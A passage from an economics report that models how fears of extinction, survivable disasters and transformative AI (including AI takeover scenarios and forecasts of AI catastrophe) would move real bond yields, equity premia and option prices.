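But these are the rates that survivors faced afterwards. In the standard model, fear of a future pandemic raises rates instead. Suppose a pandemic leaves each survivor consuming 5% more than usual, and this advantage fades over ten years. Consumption then grows more slowly than normal, and with γ = 2 the interest rate is about one point lower during that decade. Before the pandemic, savers know that if it comes, they will either be richer when the bond pays out or be dead. Both possibilities make the bond worth less to them, so the interest rate is higher. Each percentage point of yearly pandemic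 probability adds 0.09 points to the rate, plus whatever the risk of death adds (own arithmetic).

A war that destroys capital has the opposite effects. Interest rates are high afterwards because survivors start out poor and their consumption grows quickly as they rebuild. Fear of the war lowers rates beforehand because survivors would be poor, provided the bond pays enough.

Jordà, Singh and Taylor also suggest that rates are low after pandemics because survivors save more as a precaution. If so, the low rates may partly reflect fear of the next disaster, but the evidence does not separate this effect from that of the shortage of workers. Fifteen pandemics are also a small sample when the effects last for decades, and yields on early government debt include a large and changing allowance for default. Comparing pandemics with wars helps show the effects of each, but there is no record of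 how likely savers had thought either was.

### Testing the condition

The table applies the test to three hypothetical catastrophes that stop short of extinction, assuming γ = 2 and savers who have no heirs (own arithmetic). In the first, everyone survives at subsistence level. In the second, half of humanity dies and all capital remains intact. In the third, everyone survives but existing claims to property are void.

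| Catastrophe | Saver's chance of surviving | Recovery R | Survivors' marginal utility, relative to normal | Product | Change in yield per point of yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at subsistence | 100% | 1% | 1,681 times | 16.8 | −15.8 points |
| Half die, capital intact | 50% | 100% | 0.63 times | 0.31 | +0.69 points |
| Property claims void | 100% | 0% | any | 0 | +1 point |
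| Extinction | 0% | any | none | 0 | +1 point |

In the subsistence case, consumption falls from $41,000 a year, the US average in 2017 according to Martin and Pindyck, to $1,000. A bond that paid only one cent on the dollar would still be extremely good insurance, and even a tenth of a cent would be enough to lower the yield. But the bond might not pay even that much. If everyone has just enough to live on, the government can pay bondholders only by taking food from people who would then starve. The yield might fall by 16 percentage points if the bond paid one cent, or rise by one if it paid nothing.

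If half of humanity dies, output per survivor depends on how useful the leftover capital is. In a textbook economy where capital earns a third of all income, halving the number of workers reduces total output by 37% and raises output per survivor by 26%. Survivors then need money less, and each saver has only an even chance of being among them, so the yield rises by more than two-thirds as much as it would for extinction. If savers value their heirs' consumption as much as their own, the increase is 0.37 points instead of 0.69. But this assumes that the remaining workers can run everything. If hospitals, power stations and ports failed because too few people knew how to operate them, output per survivor could easily fall by 29%, enough to reverse the result.

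A revolution or an AI takeover that voids a bond but kills nobody affects the bond's value exactly as extinction does, because the survivors are not paid, however much they would have valued the money. This is true only of claims that the new authorities can cancel. Unlike people who expect extinction, those who expect to live through such an event still want to provide for it, so they have reason to move their savings into stored food, skills or assets in a country that would respect their ownership. This raises the prices of those assets and lowers the price of government bonds.

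## When the two effects cancel in a bond price

Savers can fear both extinction and a partial disaster. These fears push the safe rate in opposite directions, so the rate can look normal even when both fears are strong.

To put both risks into one price, suppose humanity survives the coming year with probability 1 − δ. If it does, a partial disaster strikes with probability p and destroys a share b of consumption. The bond pays in full as long as anyone is alive. Its price is then

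bond price = e^(−(ρ + γg)) × (1 − δ) × [1 + p(E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1)]

where E averages over disasters of different sizes. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and for small risks the interest rate is

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ − p(E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1)

The last two terms cancel when

δ = p(E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1)

The rate is then ρ + γg, as it would be if savers feared neither catastrophe. The table shows how likely a partial disaster must be to cancel an extinction risk of 1% a year (our calculation). For an extinction risk of 2%, the required probabilities double.

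| Loss b | γ | Yearly chance of a disaster that cancels δ = 1% | Average time between disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 0.96% | 104 years |
| 30% | 4 | 0.32% | 316 years |
| 50% | 2 | 0.33% | 300 years |
| 50% | 4 | 0.07% | 1,500 years |

These probabilities are plausible by historical standards. Barro counts 24 falls in output of 30% or more in his 3,500 country-years, or 0.69% a year, and ten falls of 45% or more, or 0.29% a year. With γ = 2, the effect of a 1% annual extinction risk on the interest rate would be cancelled if savers expected disasters that halve consumption to be only slightly more common than in the twentieth century. But this takes the interest rate in a world without disasters as the baseline. An economist who estimates the normal rate from past rates has already included whatever disasters savers feared then, so the probability savers assign to partial disasters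 would have to rise by the amounts in the table to hide a new fear of extinction.

### Why the answer varies so much

Extinction risk adds the same amount to the rate at every value of γ, but the effect of a partial disaster grows exponentially with γ. Economists' usual estimates imply a γ between 0.5 and 5. As γ rises across that range, the annual chance of a 50% disaster needed to cancel a 1% extinction risk falls from 2.4% to 0.03% (own arithmetic). Studying disasters more carefully wouldn't narrow this range much, because γ describes savers' preferences.

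The size of the loss matters for the same reason, and even for a well-documented disaster it can be measured in more than one way. Barro gives the example of an economy that shrinks by 35% over five years. If it would otherwise have grown by 2.5% a year, it ends up 43% below its trend. With γ = 4, the disaster probability that cancels a 1% extinction risk is 0.22% for a 35% loss and 0.12% for a 43% loss (own arithmetic).

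If the bond pays only a share R of its promise in a disaster, the condition becomes

δ = p(E[R(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1)

Suppose a disaster halves consumption and γ = 4. The yearly disaster probability that cancels a 1% extinction risk is 0.07% if the bond pays in full in a disaster, 0.14% if it pays half, and 1.7% if it pays a tenth. If the bond pays less than a sixteenth, the recovery threshold in this case, no disaster probability can cancel the extinction risk, because both risks raise the yield.

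Barro's assumption that bills partly default in 40% of disasters makes less difference. For a 30% loss with γ = 2, it raises the disaster probability needed for the two effects to cancel from 0.96% to 1.26% (own arithmetic). The effects can therefore still cancel with defaults like those of the twentieth century, but not with a general collapse of government debt.

### Danger in particular years

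So far, both risks have been the same every year. Suppose instead that savers expect an extinction risk of 2% a year in years 6 to 10 and none before or after. As in the earlier example with danger only in those years, the five-year yield does not change and the ten-year yield rises by about one point. The thirty-year yield rises by only a third of a point, because the same loss in price is spread over thirty years.

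A constant perceived risk of partial disasters cannot cancel this pattern. The table shows the effect of a constant 0.34% annual probability of disasters that halve consumption. This probability is chosen to leave the ten-year yield unchanged when γ = 2 (own arithmetic).

| Change in yield, in percentage points | 5-year | 10-year | 30-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk of 2% in years 6–10 only | 0 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
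| Partial disasters, constant probability | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Both | −1.0 | 0 | −0.7 |

The ten-year yield would be normal, but the five-year and thirty-year yields would both be well below normal. The two effects would cancel at every maturity only if savers expected partial disasters in the same years as the extinction risk, years 6 to 10, and at no other time, with a probability of 0.67% a year.

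Even then, the two effects cancel at all maturities only if the survivors' consumption never recovers. Extinction is permanent, so it eliminates the payments on ten-year and thirty-year bonds alike. But if a disaster in year 8 halves consumption and the economy returns to its old path by year 30, the thirty-year bond pays people who no longer have an unusual need for the money. Its yield then rises by the full third of a percentage point. If the economy makes up only half of the loss, the yield rises by a quarter of a point (own arithmetic). If savers expect economies to rebuild, a hidden fear of extinction should therefore be easiest to see in the yields of long-term bonds.

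The TIPS yields of 23 November 2026 in *US-Anleihen* imply an average forward rate of 2.58% for years 1 to 5, 2.98% for years 6 to 10 and 3.40% for years 11 to 30 (own arithmetic, again treating them as zero-coupon yields). An extinction risk of 2% a year in years 6 to 10 alone would add two percentage points to the middle rate, but that rate lies almost exactly halfway between the other two. Savers therefore do not seem to expect a dangerous five years followed by safety, unless they also expect partial disasters in the same five years. The yields cannot rule out a fear spread evenly over all thirty years, or one that grows gradually.

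Real yields also can't show precisely when a danger is expected. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026), the official real yields cover only maturities of 5, 7, 10, 20 and 30 years. A danger that lasted two years in the 2040s would appear only as a slightly higher average for a whole decade.

A larger problem is that long real yields move a lot for ordinary reasons. On 19 February 2026, the Treasury sold about $9 billion of new thirty-year TIPS (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Auction Results*, 2026) at a real yield of 2.473% (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). When it sold more of the same bond on 20 August, the yield was half a point higher, the highest for a thirty-year TIPS auction since October 2001, and buyers paid about 88 cents per dollar of principal before the inflation adjustment. Yields also rose outside the auctions. The monthly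 averages in the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) rose from 2.50% in May to 2.92% in September.

Tipswatch attributes the higher yields mostly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran, and also to heavy government and corporate borrowing. If savers came to believe in a 14% chance of extinction within thirty years, the formula would predict a rise of half a percentage point in the thirty-year yield (own arithmetic). A rise of that size could be hard to distinguish from the effects of war and borrowing, even if no fear of partial disasters offset it.

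### What shares would still show

Cancellation in the bond market does not extend to shares, because the equity premium rises with p but not with δ.

With ρ = 1%, γ = 2 and growth of 1%, the safe rate is 3% if savers expect neither extinction nor disaster. The table shows what happens with an extinction risk of 1%, a 0.33% chance of a disaster that halves consumption, or both. Returns are averages over futures in which humanity survives, and the share is a simple claim on consumption in a company without debt. The figures are this report's own calculations.

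| What savers fear | Safe rate | Expected return on shares | Equity premium | Share price as a multiple of yearly dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0 | 50 |
| Extinction | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 | 33 |
| Partial disaster | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 60 |
| Both | 3.0% | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 37.5 |

Savers who fear both catastrophes pay the same for bonds as savers who fear neither, but 25% less for shares.

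The premium in this example does not depend on γ. For disasters of a single size it is pb((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1), and when the two fears cancel, p((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1) equals δ. The premium must then be

equity premium = bδ

If a 1% extinction risk is offset in the bond price by the risk of disasters that destroy half of consumption, those disasters add half a percentage point to the equity premium, whatever savers' risk aversion (γ). With the range of disasters on Barro's list instead, they add 0.43 points if γ = 2 and 0.50 if γ = 4 (own arithmetic). This weak dependence on γ is an advantage because γ is the main reason the disaster probability is so uncertain.

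A rise of half a percentage point in the premium is very hard to detect when yearly share returns have a standard deviation of about 23%. An economist would need more than 8,000 years of data to establish it from average returns (own calculation, requiring the rise to equal two standard errors).

Economists can instead try to infer the premium from today's share prices, but then they have to know what profits investors expect, which is hard even in normal times. Chow and colleagues regard the effect of transformative AI on share prices as ambiguous because expected extinction lowers them, while an expected boom raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount those profits. Which of the boom's two effects is larger depends on people's willingness to move consumption between years. A 25% fall in share prices could therefore mean that investors fear two catastrophes or that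 they have become less hopeful about a boom.

### Share options

The prices of options on shares measure fear of a crash more directly. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. If that price is far below the current share price, the option is worth exercising only after a very large fall.

Ignoring ordinary discounting, a contract that pays one dollar of constant purchasing power if a partial disaster strikes within a year, and nothing otherwise, costs p(1 − b)^(−γ). This equals δ + p when the effects of extinction risk and disaster risk on the bond price cancel. In the four cases in the first table of this section, the contract would cost 1.96, 1.32, 1.33 and 1.07 cents (own arithmetic). These costs differ by less than a factor of two, although the disaster probabilities differ by a factor of 14, because a bond gains value from what people would pay for a dollar in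 a disaster. The contract's price measures that amount directly, so an economist who knew the price would not have to guess γ.

Traded put options are an imperfect substitute for this contract. They pay after any large fall in share prices, including the crash of October 1987, which no consumption disaster followed, so they are too expensive as a measure of disaster risk. Two other problems push their prices too low. An option's strike price is fixed in dollars, so if a war halves the real value of shares while consumer prices double, share prices in dollars may not fall and the option may not pay. The buyer also has to trust that the seller, the exchange and the courts will still be working after the disaster.

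The most serious limitation is that options expire too soon. Listed options on the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, extend only about five years, and most trading is in contracts that expire within a year. The VIX covers only thirty days. In the example with danger only in years 6 to 10, every listed option could expire before the danger began. Listed options would be much more useful for measuring a constant risk, because the probability of disaster would be the same next year as in year 10.

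Longer-dated options would not solve this. Suppose share prices normally rise by 6% a year. After ten years the index is 79% higher, so a disaster that halves it leaves it only about 10% below today's level (own arithmetic). A ten-year option that pays in this case must have an exercise price close to today's index level, so it will also pay if shares merely have a poor decade. Its price would therefore be a much weaker measure of disaster risk than the price of a one-year option.

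### Coincidence or common cause

If extinction and partial disasters have unrelated causes, there is no reason for the two sides of the cancellation condition to be equal. Savers might fear a financial crisis and an engineered virus for different reasons. Even if the effects happened to cancel one year, they would stop cancelling as soon as either fear changed.

A common cause makes cancellation more durable. Barro's list of possible economic disasters includes nuclear conflicts, asteroid collisions and epidemics, and a severe enough version of any of them could kill everyone. Let a be the yearly probability of such a catastrophe and f the fraction of cases in which nobody survives. Then δ = af and p = a(1 − f), and for disasters of a single size the condition becomes

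f = 1 − (1 − b)^γ

This value of f does not depend on the probability a. If f has this value, savers can come to think the catastrophe is ten times more likely without any change in the interest rate. The timing problem also largely disappears, because years with a high risk of extinction automatically have a high risk of partial disaster.

However, a common cause does not explain why f should have the value needed for the two effects to cancel. If survivors lose half of their consumption and bonds pay in full, f must be 75% with γ = 2 and 94% with γ = 4. With a 30% loss, it must be 51% or 76%, respectively (own arithmetic). In all these cases, a catastrophe must be more likely than not to cause extinction. Few people who fear nuclear war or a pandemic would consider extinction that likely. If they think that one such catastrophe in ten would kill everyone, then with a 50% loss and γ = 2,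 the effects do not come close to cancelling, and each percentage point of a lowers the rate by 2.6 points.

The possibility of default considerably lowers the f at which the two effects cancel. If bondholders expect to recover only 30% of what they are owed when consumption halves, the effects cancel when f is only 17%, with γ = 2 (own arithmetic). The catastrophes most likely to threaten everyone are probably also the most likely to ruin governments, so low recovery with moderate extinction risk is much more plausible than full recovery with near-certain extinction.

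Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, because nothing in the bond market pushes f or R towards the required values. But approximate cancellation can also mislead an economist trying to infer fear of catastrophe from yields, and it occurs across a fairly wide range of beliefs. With a 50% loss, γ = 2 and full recovery, an extra 1% yearly chance of catastrophe moves the rate by at most 0.4 points for any f between 65% and 85%. That is less than the thirty-year TIPS yield moved between the February and August auctions.

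### A "second dark age"

*AGI and the EMH*, a forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued that low long-term real rates meant transformative AI was far off, unless markets were mistaken. In the comments, a reader suggested that fear of stagnation or decline might be holding rates down. One of the three agreed that the level of rates was consistent with investors giving some probability to transformative AI and some, possibly smaller, probability to a "second dark age".

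He thought this unlikely and asked what could cause it, suggesting a sudden shortage of new ideas or an unexpectedly fast fall in birth rates. But he noted that many readers would probably give stagnation a chance of at least 5%. The philosopher William MacAskill gives it 35% in his book *What We Owe the Future*. The forecasting group Samotsvety thinks that is too high and gives a combined estimate of 5%.

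Whether a dark age can cancel the effect of a more likely extinction or AI boom on a bond's price depends on γ. Consider a thirty-year bond, with ρ = 1% and normal growth of 1%. Extinction or an AI boom well before the bond matures leaves it worth almost nothing. In a dark age where consumption shrinks by 1% a year, people end up 26% poorer than today and the bond is worth much more than usual. With γ = 2, a 4% chance of this dark age cancels a 10% chance of extinction or a boom. With γ = 1, the dark age must be 12% likely. If consumption instead stagnates for thirty years, a 12% chance is needed to cancel the same 10% risk even with γ = 2 (own arithmetic).

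If Samotsvety's 5% applied to stagnation over the next thirty years, it would therefore offset the effect on interest rates of about a 4% chance of transformative AI, and MacAskill's 35% would offset that of a 29% chance. Neither forecast is specifically about that period, so these figures are only illustrations. Still, they show why the concession in the comment thread matters. Low long-term rates are good evidence against transformative AI only if investors are confident that ordinary growth will continue without it.

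The same reply accepted that fear of stagnation might show up in the prices of other assets. The equity premium is not much help here because, in Barro's model, the possibility of a lasting fall in growth does not affect it, unlike the risk of a sudden disaster. With γ = 2, a permanent fall in growth from 1% to 0.5% would cancel the effect of a 1% annual extinction risk on the safe rate without changing the premium. Shares would fall from 50 times their yearly dividend to 40 (own arithmetic), but lower expected profits alone could cause the same fall.

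## Which kind of catastrophe AI would be for a bondholder

Fear of stagnation, or of an AI disaster that most people survive, could hide expectations of transformative AI in the bond market. Four questions help determine how an AI scenario would affect a bond. Is the bondholder alive when the payment is due? Is she poorer than she would otherwise have been? Does the bond pay in real terms? Does the event happen before the bond matures?

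If the bond matures first, the event hardly matters to its price. Otherwise the other three answers go into the recovery test used earlier for catastrophes that kill some people and impoverish others. Suppose the event has a yearly probability of a, kills a share k of the population and costs each survivor a share b of her consumption. If the bond pays a share R of its promise, its yield changes by

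a × [1 − (1 − k)·R·(1 − b)^(−γ)]

The table applies this to six versions of an AI future, with γ = 2 (own arithmetic). The losses are illustrations, not forecasts.

| What AI does | Is she alive? | Her consumption | Share of promise paid | Change in yield per point of yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | No | None | Irrelevant | +1.00 |
| Takes control and cancels property claims | Yes | Any level | 0% | +1.00 |
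| Takes control, honours claims, leaves people poorer | Yes | Down 30% | 100% | −1.04 |
| Enables an attack that destroys part of output | Almost certainly | Down 20% | 100% | −0.56 |
| Causes a boom that passes her by | Yes | Down 25% | 100% | −0.78 |
| Makes everyone ten times richer | Yes | Up tenfold | 100% | +0.99 |

### Extinction by definition

Chow and colleagues consider only two AI scenarios in detail, a growth boom and "unaligned AI", which they define as technology that causes human extinction. Neither scenario covers an AI disaster with survivors, although the survey they cite to show that researchers are worried grouped extinction with severe disempowerment.

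Andrews and Farboodi note in a footnote that if AI is a rare disaster of the kind Barro studied, it moves real interest rates in the opposite direction from expected human extinction.

Both sides reason correctly about their own scenarios, but they disagree about which catastrophe people fear from AI. Considering only extinction is risky for anyone who uses interest rates to forecast AI. The survivable disasters in the table lower the rate by between 0.56 and 1.04 points when bonds pay in full, and with γ = 4 each would lower it by more than extinction raises it (own arithmetic). Investors could therefore take AI very seriously and still accept low yields.

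### Attacks and accidents

An AI-enabled attack is the closest match to the disasters in Barro's data. Most bondholders survive it but are poorer afterwards, so the remaining uncertainty is whether they will be paid. If an attack destroys 20% of consumption and relative risk aversion (γ) is 2, fear of it lowers the yield only if bondholders expect to recover at least 64% of what they are owed (own arithmetic). Recovery would stay far above that level if a cyberattack stopped the Treasury's payments for a month, but it might not if the attack permanently destroyed the records of who owns which bonds.

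AI could also make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Kung and co-authors in which good news about AI improves the government's expected finances. Better finances would raise R in every kind of disaster, including those unrelated to AI.

### Living without control

Permanent loss of control is harder to classify, because control concerns who makes decisions, while a bond's value depends on who gets to consume. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026), Growiec and Prettner expect people to hand over decisions for ordinary economic reasons, since companies that keep slow humans in charge lose business to those that don't. An AI that gained power this way might leave contracts and courts alone, at least for a while.

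Bonds could be very valuable to someone who loses her wages to machines but keeps her savings, because she needs the income from those savings more than before. But if the AI gives everyone a fixed ration and lets nobody buy more, the bond pays nothing in real terms, even if the dollars arrive on time. The yield then rises as much as it would for extinction, even though everyone is alive and perhaps comfortable.

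People who assign a probability to "disempowerment" rarely say which of these they mean. Growiec and Prettner put extinction and permanent disempowerment into one category, doom. This is reasonable for asking how much society should pay to avoid either, but it obscures whether the risk raises or lowers interest rates.

### A boom that leaves the investor poorer

A bondholder can suffer a disaster even if total consumption doesn't fall. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden jump in AI productivity that makes the economy richer but the typical investor poorer.

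The economy consists of a household that sets the prices of publicly traded shares and a group of AI owners who hold private companies that the household cannot buy into. Consumption grows by 2% in a normal year, but there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", in which total consumption jumps by 50% and the household's share halves. The household then consumes 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of what it otherwise would have. With γ = 4, its marginal utility becomes 3.2 times as high. Some singularities cause extinction instead.

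AI companies pay 15% of all dividends on public shares initially and 32% after a singularity. Their dividends more than triple when the household becomes poorer, so it will pay a lot for their shares as insurance. The first four columns below come from Chen's results. He gives no safe interest rate, so the last column is this report's calculation from his assumptions.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Cases that end in extinction | AI share price, as a multiple of dividends | Price of other shares, as a multiple of dividends | Fall in the safe rate |
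|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 0.2 points |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.1 points |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.1 points |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.5 points |

Extinction risk weakens the effect on the safe rate but is far too small to reverse it, which would require 68% of singularities to kill everyone (own arithmetic). The level of the safe rate is less believable than the change in it. Without any singularity, Chen's assumptions imply a rate of about 12%, for the same reason as in Barro's model, which combines γ = 4 with steady growth.

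In Barro's model, fear of disaster widens the equity premium because shares lose value when people are poor. In Chen's model, it narrows the premium because total dividends rise by half when the household is poor, which makes shares better insurance than bonds. Each percentage point of singularity risk lowers the safe rate by about 2.2 points and the expected return on the whole stock market by about 3.2, so the premium falls by about a point (own derivation). An economist who used a wider premium to tell fear of disaster from fear of extinction would therefore fail to detect the kind of disaster Chen models.

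This result depends on the household being unable to share in the gains. If it could buy the private companies, it would consume 50% more after a singularity, and each percentage point of probability would raise the safe rate by 0.8 points instead of lowering it by 2.2 (own arithmetic). Taxes could have a similar effect. Chen considers a transfer from AI owners to the household, part of which is wasted. Under his main assumptions, a tax of about 20% on the owners' consumption would prevent any loss to the household, so the singularity would no longer lower the rate (own arithmetic). Expectations about redistribution can therefore change the sign of the effect even if expectations about technology stay the same.

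AI agents wrote nearly all of this paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied an outline and tests, and in his preface he lists the mistakes he knows about. One proposition, about whether households would try to block AI, is wrong as stated. There is at least one other error, in an example with tenfold growth. The paper gives a 160,000-fold rise in marginal utility, but the household's consumption only halves, so with γ = 4 the correct figure is 16. The main price formula is sound and reproduces the published values for non-AI shares (own check).

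The assumption that AI owners do not trade in public markets is a weaker point. Founders of AI companies can buy Treasury bonds, and they would want fewer of them if they expected to become much richer. The rate would then fall by less than in the table, and the difference would depend on how much of the bond market's money belongs to people who expect to gain.

### Abundance and extinction in the same price

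A boom that reaches bondholders has nearly the same effect on bonds as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi's result for unlimited plenty roughly holds for limited plenty too. If everyone becomes ten times richer and γ = 2, a bond payment is worth 1% of its normal value to its holder, so the yield rises 99% as much as it would for extinction. With γ = 1 it rises 90% as much, and with γ = 0.5, 68% (own arithmetic).

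Share prices can be a better guide than bond prices to whether investors expect extinction or abundance. Extinction makes both shares and bonds worthless. If abundance raises dividends and consumption tenfold and γ = 1, the extra dividends exactly offset the lower value of each dollar to the owner, so expecting abundance lowers bond prices but leaves share prices unchanged. With γ = 2, the payment on a share keeps a tenth of its normal value, and the payment on a bond keeps a hundredth (own arithmetic).

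Growiec and Prettner's range of scenarios shows how much this matters. They describe the future as a series of branches:

- Transformative AI arrives, with probability p₁.
- It takes over the main decisions, with probability p₂.
- Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, with probability p₃.
- If its goals are good at first, they go wrong later and nobody can correct them, with probability p₄.

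The probability of doom is then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The remaining takeovers lead to what Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, in which the economy might grow by 20% to 30% a year. They argue that growth this fast requires a takeover because human decisions would otherwise slow it down.

The probability of either doom or cornucopia is p₁p₂, which does not depend on p₃ or p₄ (own derivation). If a bond is nearly worthless in both cases, its price reflects the chance that AI takes over but gives almost no information about whether the takeover goes well.

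In one of their numerical illustrations, all four probabilities are 50%, which gives a 25% chance of takeover and a 19% chance of doom. In another, AI is certain to arrive and 80% likely to take over, but p₃ and p₄ are only 10%, so the chance of doom is 15%. If any takeover happens within thirty years, the thirty-year yield rises by about 1 percentage point in the first case and 5.4 in the second (own arithmetic, ignoring faster growth without a takeover). The second case therefore has a much higher interest rate despite its lower chance of doom. This would change if people survived a bad takeover poorer but still owning bonds that paid.

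### What the surveys ask

To work out which effect is larger, an economist needs separate probabilities for extinction and for disasters with survivors. The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, does not provide them. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

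Suppose savers share the median view and expect the event within thirty years. If all of the 5% is extinction, the thirty-year yield rises by 0.17 points. If all of it is disempowerment in which people lose half of their consumption and bonds still pay, the yield falls by 0.47 points with γ = 2 (own arithmetic). The survey answer is consistent with both cases. A later survey doesn't separate them either. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that researchers asked in December 2024 about extinction or "extreme disempowerment" gave a median of 10%, with a quarter at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above.

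Public statements are no clearer about whether they mean extinction or a catastrophe that people could survive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as giving a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports his 25% as the chance of "human extinction". The title of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, also refers to extinction, but the article reports a statement by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Growiec and Prettner treat the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate as a chance of extinction, although Ord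 was estimating existential catastrophe, which people can survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many experts give no time frame, so their figures cannot be converted into yearly risks.

At the other extreme, the word "catastrophe" can refer to events too small to affect interest rates. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to qualify, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). That threshold is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output.

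### From forecasts to an interest rate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest forecasts with a clear threshold. They come from a survey in May and June 2026 of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The survey counted an event as an AI catastrophe only if AI killed over a tenth of the world's population within five years.

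The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, the median forecasts were 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. The Institute gives the experts' forecasts without a scenario as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It also runs a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that these put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%.

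A 2% chance spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2050 is about 0.08% a year, and a 5% chance is about 0.21% a year (own arithmetic). An even spread fits the rapid scenario well, since the 1% forecast for 2030 also implies about 0.2% a year.

These forecasts separate mass death from milder harm, but they still combine extinction with catastrophes that most people survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's published summary gives no separate figure for extinction. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave median probabilities of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for AI-caused extinction, which suggests that about 18% of AI catastrophes would kill everyone. This share is dated and rough, and a ratio of two medians need not match what any one forecaster believed. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts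 and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, but accuracy on short-term questions is weak evidence of who is right about extinction.

The next table combines this 18% share with the 2026 forecasts to show changes in the yield, in percentage points (own calculations). It assumes that the other catastrophes kill 10% of people, the minimum under the definition, and that savers do not count their heirs' consumption as their own.

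| Loss b to each survivor | γ | No progress scenario, bond pays in full | Rapid progress, bond pays in full | Rapid progress, bond pays 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| 30% | 4 | −0.17 | −0.44 | +0.02 |
| 50% | 2 | −0.16 | −0.41 | +0.02 |
| 50% | 4 | −0.89 | −2.27 | −0.53 |

If every AI catastrophe were extinction, the yield would rise by 0.08 points without a progress scenario and by 0.21 points with rapid progress. On these forecasts, the disaster effect is larger than the extinction effect as long as bonds pay in full. The 18% extinction share could be quite wrong without changing that, because extinction would have to account for 46% of AI catastrophes before the yield rose with a 30% loss and γ = 2, and for 93% with a 50% loss and γ = 4 (own arithmetic). The result depends more on whether bonds pay in full, since a 30% recovery reverses the sign in three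 of the four rows.

Most of the effects are also too small to detect. Thirty-year real yields moved by half a percentage point between two auctions in 2026 for reasons that probably had little to do with AI. Only a 50% loss combined with γ = 4 produces a change that would stand out, and that combination assumes both a very severe disaster and very cautious savers.

Smaller AI disasters would have little effect on the real interest rate. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If each event cost $100 billion, this risk would lower the rate by about 0.01 percentage points even with γ = 4 (own arithmetic).

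A saver with more extreme beliefs would reach a different answer. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. He is unusually clear in specifying both extinction and a date. If investors agreed with him, the ten-year yield would rise by about one point. With γ = 2, a further 3.5% chance of a survivable disaster that halved consumption would cancel the rise (own arithmetic).

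*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to all such figures because no validated model or method produces them. This is a strong objection to using them as estimates of the true risk, but it matters less here because bond prices depend on what investors believe, even if they believe it for poor reasons. The more relevant weakness is that the people surveyed are forecasters and AI experts, whose beliefs may be quite different from those of large bond investors.

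### What happens first

When artificial general intelligence (AGI) is expected to arrive affects which bonds are exposed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century and, if it does, expects it in 2047. Someone who accepts this forecast and thinks that only AGI could cause extinction would expect a ten-year bond bought now to mature before AGI arrives, but a thirty-year bond to still be outstanding. AI-enabled attacks don't require AGI, so fear of them could lower short-term yields while fear of extinction raises long-term ones.

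The order of events also matters, and in several of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios extinction follows a period of rapid growth. An AI might supply everything it has learned to value but not something people need to stay alive, such as breathable air, once technology lets it produce one without the other. Or growth might slowly increase the danger through pollution, new weapons or the loss of human purpose.

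Extinction that follows a boom of this kind adds almost nothing to bond yields. Suppose savers see a 20% chance that AI makes everyone twenty times richer within ten years. With γ = 2, a bond payment after the boom is worth only 1/400 of its normal value, so the thirty-year yield rises by 0.74 percentage points. If savers then learn that half of these booms would end in extinction before the bond matured, the yield rises by only another 0.001 points (own arithmetic).

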